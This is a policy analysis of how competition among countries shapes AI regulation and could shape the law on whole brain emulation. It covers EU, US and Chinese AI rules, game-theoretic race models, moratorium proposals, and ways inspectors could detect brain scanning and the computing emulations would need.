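Weak enforcement can loosen a law without anyone amending it. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is very few people to check the work of the world's largest technology companies, but the small staff may reflect tight budgets and slow hiring more than fear of foreign rivals.

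### The United States and China

The United States had less regulation to loosen, because it had no comprehensive federal AI law. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order entitled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which withdrew several of the Biden administration's safety and transparency measures. The word "Leadership" in the title is an open appeal to international competition. Lancieri and colleagues see the order as a move towards the commercial interests of American AI companies. Both explanations could be true.

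Lawmakers have not always accepted the argument from competition. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. By December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, though none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes them. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before release. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and voter surveys that Uuk cites suggest that worries about AI and data centres contributed. American voters can therefore push for stricter rules even while their government tries to stay ahead of China.

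China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Its Interim Measures require companies that offer such systems to the public to follow the government's content restrictions, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. An earlier draft would have required everything the systems generated to be true and accurate. The final version requires companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempts systems not offered to the public in China. The government may have softened the draft to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones, but no company could have met the original standard, because language models make mistakes.

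China kept its controls on content because the government wants them for its own political purposes. The controls burden companies, which have to test and filter their systems, but China has still become the main rival to the United States in AI.

### How much did competition explain?

The EU comes closest to fitting the claim. It loosened its rules 18 months after the American order, much faster than Germany or the United States changed course on stem cells. The Commission opened its proposal by promising to strengthen Europe's competitiveness.

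The Commission's other reason was that the organisations that write technical standards were late, as were many of the national authorities responsible for enforcing the AI Act. Companies would have had to meet requirements before anyone had told them how. The final law's preamble gives only this reason for the new high-risk deadlines. It mentions competitiveness elsewhere, where it calls for standards to help companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product laws.

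Late standards were a good reason for some delay, but they don't explain why the Commission also wanted to end a registration requirement and relax the duty to train staff. Concern about costs and competitiveness explains those changes better. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.002 per cent of the EU's annual output, so savings on paperwork alone would hardly help Europe catch up. Raposo, who thinks the act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels has mostly gained time.

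Europe mostly kept its rules on general-purpose models, although that is where it is furthest behind American and Chinese companies. If fear of those companies had been the main reason Europe loosened its AI rules, we might expect it to have loosened these first. But keeping them is weaker evidence that Europe will resist competitive pressure than it looks, because most of the companies they affect are American, and Europe loses less by regulating other countries' companies than its own.

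On this evidence, competition can delay and loosen rules without abolishing them. We can't tell from this case whether competition would overturn a ban, because AI was legal in all three places throughout. Postponing a requirement to document a hiring program is also a much smaller step than legalising the copying and employment of human minds. The act's bans are a closer comparison, and the omnibus added to them. However, the newly banned systems make sexual images of people without their consent. No government expects these systems to enrich its country, so, as with cloning, the ban is easy to keep.

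European officials have also responded to competition by seeking common international rules. The US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and promised to keep seeking an agreement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Twenty other countries have signed a proposal led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. These efforts have not produced a binding agreement, but they show that a government worried about laxer rivals can seek common rules instead of copying them.

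### A race in which teams give up safety

The laws of 2025 and 2026 show how governments acted given the stakes at the time. Two mathematical models explore how competitors might behave if winning mattered much more. The first appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Shulman also made the claim about emulation, in a 2010 paper.

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success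 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ / (en),

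or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. Safety improves if µ is large, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
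| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

A race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because teams that know they are weak take more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. Good forecasts of which country is closest to emulating a human brain might therefore speed up a race as well as give governments time to prepare.

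Enmity, e, is the most useful part of the model for thinking about emulation. It would be low for a country that could buy cheap emulated work from abroad, because that country would share in a rival's success, and high for a country that feared conquest. With five contenders and µ at 1, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' take every precaution if e is at most 0.2. Trade could therefore prevent a race, but only if it gave the losers most of what they would have gained by winning.

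The model fits emulation badly in other ways. It assumes that every team has already entered the race, whereas a country that bans emulation stays out. In the model, only the winner's lack of precautions matters, but a government that legalised emulation and came second would still have to answer to voters who hated the new law. The model also treats the harm as an accident that might not happen, whereas many people would object to emulation most when it worked. It better describes countries that already permit emulation, since they might compete by testing copies less thoroughly or giving them fewer rights.

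### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the second model, in which competitors can watch each other and change their behaviour. Two players race through a fixed number of rounds, with a small benefit to share in each round and a large prize at the end. Safe players take precautions, which reduce their payoff, and move at speed 1. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move at a higher speed v, but with probability r they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. They may also be caught in any round, in which case they earn nothing for that round. Over time, players copy whoever is doing better. Some use a conditional strategy, starting safe and then doing whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

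If the prize is close and large, speed matters most. Two unsafe players reach it v times as fast as two safe ones, but each loses the winnings with probability r. If r is greater than 1 − 1/v, both would therefore do better if both were safe. But an unsafe player always beats a safe one to the prize, so safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3v).

Suppose skipping precautions makes a player 50 per cent faster. If the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, the players do best by taking it, and regulation would make them worse off. If the risk is above 78 per cent, they choose safety without regulation. Regulation helps only between those figures, where all the players would be better off taking precautions but skip them by imitating each other. This middle range grows with more than two players, because a single unsafe player can win the race.

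If the prize will take a long time to win, the benefits of each round matter more, and safe strategies usually spread without intervention. Some players are then more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

This model is closer to regulatory competition, because governments copy policies that seem to work. If the claim is right, countries that forbid emulation would follow the conditional strategy, keeping their ban until a rival permits it. The two versions of the race also resemble the slow and fast growth that Hanson and his critics debate, since the final prize would matter most if a rival's economy doubled every month.

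But the model measures welfare only by what the players earn. If permitting emulation made a country's economy grow ten times as fast, permission would be the better choice under the formula unless the risk of ruin was above 90 per cent. The model gives no weight to the emulations' own interests or to voters who think copying people is wrong. It also assumes that the players are equally strong and can't trade, so it leaves out small countries that a chip embargo could stop and countries that forbid emulation but buy work done by emulations abroad.

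Both models also leave out lobbying. *Both eyes open* (2023), a later study of how to regulate AI developers, warns that companies might reward regulators for approving their systems, and that a captured regulator could be worse than none because it would make politicians think the problem was under control. The study's model also leaves out regulatory capture.

People playing the part of governments don't behave exactly as either model predicts. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams represent countries and AI companies. The companies usually ended up racing each other, and they emphasised safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private. Governments were slow to make policy and mostly reacted to events. Players sometimes agreed to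 slow down, usually after a government stepped in, but they found it hard to trust each other and often cheated. The designers set up the game to resemble a race, so it can't show how likely a real one is.

No authority can order governments to slow down the way a government can order its own companies to. Governments would have to agree on limits to emulation and find a way to detect cheating, perhaps by controlling the computers that emulations would need.

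## Proposals to restrict brain emulation

No country appears to have a law that mentions brain emulation. The Observer Research Foundation's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026) describes an "emerging regulatory gap" around neural data and the reconstruction of mental states from brain signals. Its recommendations to the Indian government cover privacy, encryption, audits and supervised trials, but would not settle whether making an emulation is allowed.

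People may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, so most countries would permit brain emulation by default. Competition could keep it legal by discouraging governments from passing bans. People who argue that permission would spread usually describe governments lifting bans, but there are none to lift. Preventing a ban would take less pressure than repealing one, because repeal requires winning a vote, while a minister who wants to avoid a ban may only have to let a bill run out of time.

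### What existing law covers

Chile has gone furthest in protecting brain data. Since 2021 its constitution has required lawmakers to protect brain activity and any data that comes from it. Lee writes in *The Neurotechnology Race Has Begun* that the aim was to protect brain data like an organ, which nobody may buy, sell or traffic.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, then sued Emotiv, a San Francisco company that sells a headset for recording the brain's electrical activity. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he couldn't export them without a paid account. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete them and told the health authority to make sure the headset complied with Chilean law. But Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that in 2024 the authority decided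 the headset fell outside its usual powers, because Emotiv didn't sell it for diagnosis or treatment and it therefore wasn't a medical device. A bill with more detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the lower house in April 2026.

The amendment would probably help a living Chilean whose brain data a company used without consent. It fits the standard plan for emulation poorly, because the donor would have agreed to the scan and would be dead. The scan would also record the brain's structure, whereas the amendment protects its activity. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino argue in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that structural data deserve stronger protection than functional data because they reveal more permanent characteristics, but they note that data law doesn't yet make this distinction. Deletion would also be an awkward remedy,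 since it is harmless for a headset's recordings but might kill someone if applied to an emulation.

Privacy laws elsewhere have similar limits. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut treat neural data as a distinct category of personal information, and Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes further state bills, including one in Alabama. These laws govern how companies collect and use the data, so a company could usually go ahead with an emulation if the donor consented. The European Union's data protection law doesn't apply to dead people's data.

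The closest thing to a worldwide standard is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it covers products from design to disposal but isn't legally binding. UK National Commission for UNESCO's *The Ethics of Neurotechnology* defines neurotechnology as tools that can measure, analyse or influence the human nervous system. This definition clearly includes headsets and implants, and perhaps the microscopes that would image a donated brain. It includes running an emulation only if a program can count as a human nervous system. Bulgaria (2024) complained that the definition in an earlier draft was so broad that it could cover almost any technology that predicts neural states.

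Laws on human tissue come closer to controlling the first step, scanning the brain. Britain's Human Tissue Act requires consent before anyone uses a dead person's tissue for research, and American states let adults donate their bodies to science. Homicide law would stop a laboratory from scanning a healthy volunteer, since the procedure destroys the brain. But the British act applies to material that contains cells, so it doesn't cover digital images. Tissue laws have little bearing on how laboratories use those images.

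Consent can also go out of date. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues mention collections of human tissue from a time when nobody could identify a donor from an unlabelled sample. Scientists now can, though the donors never agreed to be identified. A brain donated to Alzheimer's research today might likewise contain enough information for an emulation 20 years from now, and few consent forms are likely to mention that possibility.

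### A moratorium until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) makes the most sweeping proposal, a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at conscious experience in machines or knowingly risks producing it. He argues that nobody should risk a large and perhaps irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber people, and nobody can calculate how much they would suffer, because no good theory of consciousness or suffering applies to machines. He also wants governments to fund research on these questions. Depending on the results, they could end the ban early or extend it.

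Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and be able to represent some of its own states as bad. It must also be unable to experience those states as mere representations, so that it can't distance itself from them. An engineer might prevent suffering in an AI designed from scratch by leaving out one of these conditions, but not in a faithful emulation of a person, because the original brain meets all four. Metzinger's argument is therefore stronger against emulation than against ordinary AI, provided that emulations can be conscious.

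Krzanowski (2024) objects in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* that the proposal rests on a category error. He describes the consciousness that would make AI more useful as a set of "cognitive-like capacities", which a machine could presumably have without feeling anything. This objection is reasonable for chatbots but weaker for a copy of a brain that is known to feel pain.

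The moratorium's breadth is a bigger problem. An emulated mouse might suffer, so a ban on knowingly taking that risk would stop most of the emulation work between the fruit fly and the human, including any medical research that depended on that work. Metzinger also concedes that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

From 2018 to 2020 he sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which removed artificial suffering from its final documents. He says this was mainly because industry lobbyists saw discussion of long-term risks as a threat to their marketing. He has since urged the EU to ban the research on its own territory and seek agreements with other countries, but he lists this among the goals that nobody could honestly expect to achieve in a realistic time. He still wants the ban, though he accepts much of the case for jurisdiction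 shopping and expects AI research in general to move to countries with low safety standards.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that developers should wait to create minds such as brain emulations until they can make them safe without mistreating them. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she is safe to sell, its engineers deceive her about where she is, erase her memory, and induce fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts. Each of these would be a serious wrong if done to a human. Bradley and Saad admit that it may be unrealistic to avoid creating such minds altogether.

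Their story also shows how a badly drafted law could push people towards emulation. After AI disasters in the 2030s, governments ban any AI model more advanced than the best one of 2030. The ban doesn't cover emulation research, so by 2080 emulation has become the most promising route to general AI. A ban on emulation could fail in the same way if it covered only copies of a particular person. Eth (2017) distinguishes emulation from "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows features of the human brain without copying anyone's brain. Emma, a blend of thousands of people, falls somewhere between the two.

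### Treating emulated animals as animals

A milder approach would allow emulations but regulate how researchers treat them. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which scientists should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If an experiment would be too painful to perform on a living mouse, they shouldn't perform it on an emulated one. In a talk posted as IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), Sandberg recommends caution because nobody can tell whether an emulated mouse feels anything.

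The principle would be fairly easy to write into law, because many countries already have committees that approve experiments on mammals. It would not stop the field and might help it. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* notes that some people hope virtual animals will replace real ones in medical research. However, Sandberg said in a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would It Be Evil to Build a Functional Brain* that developing accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on living ones first.

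The number of copies would be harder to deal with. A laboratory that runs a painful test on one emulated mouse could run it on a million copies overnight, and committees that approve experiments cage by cage aren't used to that scale. The principle also protects people less than it seems to. Chomanski (2022) considers protections for human-like and animal-like emulations separately. An obvious reason to separate them is that an emulated person could complain, hire a lawyer or vote, if the law allowed it, while an emulated mouse would always depend on someone else to enforce the rules.

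### The case for starting early

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist and digital rights advocate, and Sandberg reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Metzinger's. They argue that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also think, with less confidence, that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More people would then have been scanned by the time emulation first worked, so the first group of emulations would be larger. Hanson made a similar case against delay.

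Metzinger's proposed moratorium could lead to a dangerously sudden start, because chip makers would go on improving computers until it ended. On the other hand, an early start would mean making emulations before anyone knew whether they suffered. Which danger is worse depends partly on how fast an emulation economy could grow. If Caplan is right that the world economy couldn't double in a year, a sudden start would be far less dangerous, and waiting would therefore carry less risk.

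The advice to hurry has also become less convincing. Computers are far ahead of scanning, so an early start now would mean spending heavily on scanning and models of brain cells. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial progress on these would mostly speed up AI.

Eckersley and Sandberg's other main recommendation, made tentatively, is to use open scientific methods and free software, provided computers can be made secure. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep others from using their computers. If computing power is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise international politics, and openness might make matters worse.

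It isn't clear that that condition holds. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley said that engineers could build computers that are encrypted at every level, but that nobody does because such machines are less convenient. Cloud companies often encrypt data on its way to their servers and then process it unencrypted. An emulation would be processed whenever it ran, so whoever controlled the server could copy or alter it.

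If emulation software were published, more countries could be the first to use it, making it more likely that some country would permit emulated workers. But the first country would have a shorter lead, which would frighten other governments less. Publication would also make a later ban harder to enforce, because nobody can recall published software.

### Banning an industry before it exists

Another proposal is a worldwide ban on selling computers made with living human brain cells for commercial, military or consumer use. Carefully regulated research could continue. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grows human neurons on silicon chips, sells the machines and rents access to them over the internet. Its chief executive hopes it will become something like Nvidia.

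Its author accepts that today's systems probably don't matter morally, but argues that human brain cells are the one material known to support consciousness, and that a market would reward companies for making the systems larger and more capable. The author also thinks preventing an industry is far easier than dismantling one, and gives factory farming as the main example. Many people dislike how it treats animals, but campaigners have to fight established companies, their lobbyists and consumers' habits. A third argument is that a ban would set a precedent for protecting conscious software.

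One serious objection is that a law protecting human tissue might reinforce the idea that only biological minds matter, which would leave emulations worse off. The author answers that campaigners could frame the ban around consciousness. Another is that a global ban would be unenforceable. In response, the author cites international limits on human experimentation and on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The second example is weak because the best-known pause in that research was a temporary one that flu scientists imposed on themselves.

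The ban wouldn't apply to emulations, which contain no living cells, but a legislature could copy its design. It could let scientists emulate brains but forbid anyone to sell the emulations' work. This would remove the only permission the economic argument depends on and still allow medical research. Such a law would be easiest to pass now, when no company earns anything from emulated workers. The bans on cloning babies came before any industry existed and have lasted, though there was little money to be made by breaking them.

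An early ban prevents a lobby from forming at home but not an industry from growing abroad, and the claim is that foreign success would eventually lead the country to lift its ban. If research had continued under the ban, the country's scientists would know how to make emulated workers, and only a change in the law would be needed to start. That would make the ban easier to lift later, but it would also let the government wait and see, because the country could catch up quickly.

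### Cooperation or competition

In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) describe four scenarios for brain emulation by 2063. They base these on two factors they find especially uncertain: whether engineers can develop tiny probes that collect data from neurons in a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation becomes cooperative or competitive. They think the most likely scenario is one in which emulation works and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

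This is a useful corrective to the idea that the technology must lead to competition. But the first country to profit could change the culture, so early cooperation might not last. Thirteen years later, the probes look like the less likely half of their forecast, since the leading plans rely on slicing dead brains. If probes did work, the person scanned would be a living research subject, so ethics boards would have a say, and privacy laws written for headsets would fit much better. Inspectors would also have no brain-slicing factory to look for.

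### What inspectors could see

Scanning is the most visible stage of brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human brain would have to be cut into 30 to 40 million sections, each 30 nanometres thick. Imaging them with today's best electron microscopes would take about 192,000 microscope-years. Even if microscopes became a hundred times faster, a country would need about 190 of them to scan one brain in ten years. Few companies make these microscopes, so inspectors could start with their sales records. Inspection would be harder if laboratories switched to swelling the tissue until the synapses can be seen with a light microscope, because light microscopes are very common.

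The images would be hard to hide because, even at the best compression reported so far, those of one human brain would fill at least half a million 30-terabyte hard disks. The finished model, at 3.5 petabytes, would fit on about 120 such disks, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second could send it abroad in just over three days. Once the model existed, its makers could delete the images and close the laboratory. A government could hand over one copy of the model and keep another without any inspector being able to prove it.

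A ban on scanning works only until the first good model is finished. After that, computers are the scarce resource. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a central estimate of 20,000 H100 chips for one emulation. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the emulation would use 28 megawatts, about as much as 23,000 American homes. A site like that needs a large grid connection, a very large order of chips, and a cooling plant that satellites can photograph.

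Inspectors who found the building would still have to find out what its chips were doing, because ordinary AI already fills many data centres of this size. The largest have nearly 100 times as many as the 20,000 chips here. Inspectors might be able to tell from the pattern of use, since an emulation would fill the chips' memory but barely use the circuits that AI models rely on most. They could also demand to see the programs, but the strong encryption that Eckersley and Sandberg would want, to prevent the theft of emulations, would also stop inspectors from reading them.

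Cheaper computing would make restricting emulation harder. In a separate paper that simulates when emulation might arrive, Sandberg estimates energy use from Koomey's law, the observation that the number of calculations computers do per unit of energy roughly doubles every few years. The table starts from 20,000 chips and assumes, for illustration, that the power needed halves every 2.5 years and the cost halves every 1.7 years.

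| Year | Power for one emulation | Cost of an hour of computer time | Power for a million emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 28 megawatts | $40,000 | 28,000 gigawatts |
| 2036 | 1.8 megawatts | $680 | 1,800 gigawatts |
| 2046 | 110 kilowatts | $11 | 110 gigawatts |
| 2056 | 7 kilowatts | 20 cents | 7 gigawatts |

These trends may well slow down, and memory has recently become more expensive. But if they held, a single emulation in 2046, about when optimists expect the first one, would need no more power than a large supermarket. There might then never be an early period in which every emulation needs a conspicuous site.

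A workforce of emulations would stay detectable for much longer than a single copy. A million emulations in 2046 would draw 110 gigawatts, more than a hundred large power stations produce. A few hidden emulations would not make a country rich enough to frighten its neighbours, so inspectors could miss small violations and still prevent the pressure on other countries to follow. Small violations would still matter to campaigners who want to prevent suffering, because even one hidden emulation might have a terrible life.

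### When one country refuses

Inspection matters when a country has promised not to use emulations and might be cheating. In Hanson's and Shulman's arguments, the permitting country has made no such promise and permits emulation openly, so the issue is how other countries can respond. The table compares four arrangements, depending on who refuses to take part.

| Arrangement | A small country that imports chips refuses | The United States or China refuses |
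|---|---|---|
| National ban | The ban can survive, and firms can buy the work abroad | Fear of military weakness may break the ban |
| Treaty | Members can tolerate or punish it | The treaty probably fails |
| Control of chips | It works while emulation needs many chips | It has much less effect |
| Permission with rights and taxes | Some employers move there | Pay and taxes elsewhere fall towards its level |

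A country can ban emulation within its borders without any other country's agreement, and whether the ban lasts depends on how much its own voters are willing to give up. Such a ban is enough for people who object to their own country taking part, but it does not achieve Metzinger's aim of preventing suffering, because suffering in a foreign data centre is just as bad.

A treaty would work only if the country that refuses to restrict emulation signed it, or were too weak for its absence to matter. Many signatures alone would not be enough. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the neurotechnology recommendation, but it binds none of them. Even that took two years from November 2023, when members asked for a text. A binding treaty would take longer, and the attempt to agree one on cloning failed. Negotiators would do best to start before any country had an emulation industry to defend, which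 is also the reason for acting early in the living-cell proposal.

Chip controls can work without the other country's consent if it depends on imported chips. The countries that make the chips would have to agree among themselves and give up the sales. Because the same chips run emulations and ordinary AI, the controls would cut off both. That makes the threat more powerful, but a government might reasonably see it as an attack on its whole economy and respond in kind. Chips already delivered would keep working, and a stockpile would run more emulations as the number of chips needed for each one fell. Chip controls could delay emulation while countries negotiate a treaty, but they are unlikely to replace one.

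Under the fourth arrangement, countries would permit emulated workers rather than prohibit them, give them wages and legal protection, and tax the proceeds, much as Hanson preferred. This requires less than a treaty does from a country that refuses prohibition, since that country could use emulations as long as it didn't undercut the others too badly. But permission would then have spread, as the claim predicts, and countries would be debating its terms.

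Governments would probably give up rights for emulations sooner than taxes on their work. A government can tax emulated work when a local firm buys it from abroad, at least if the firm declares it. But it can't tell from a finished contract whether the emulation that wrote it was paid or later deleted. Some legislators may not want to grant emulations rights at all. *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes a state bill that would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and deny them any form of legal personhood. If a court counted emulations as AI systems, a law like that would let employers use them but deny them legal protection, so employers looking for the cheapest place to run them would have no need to leave Ohio.
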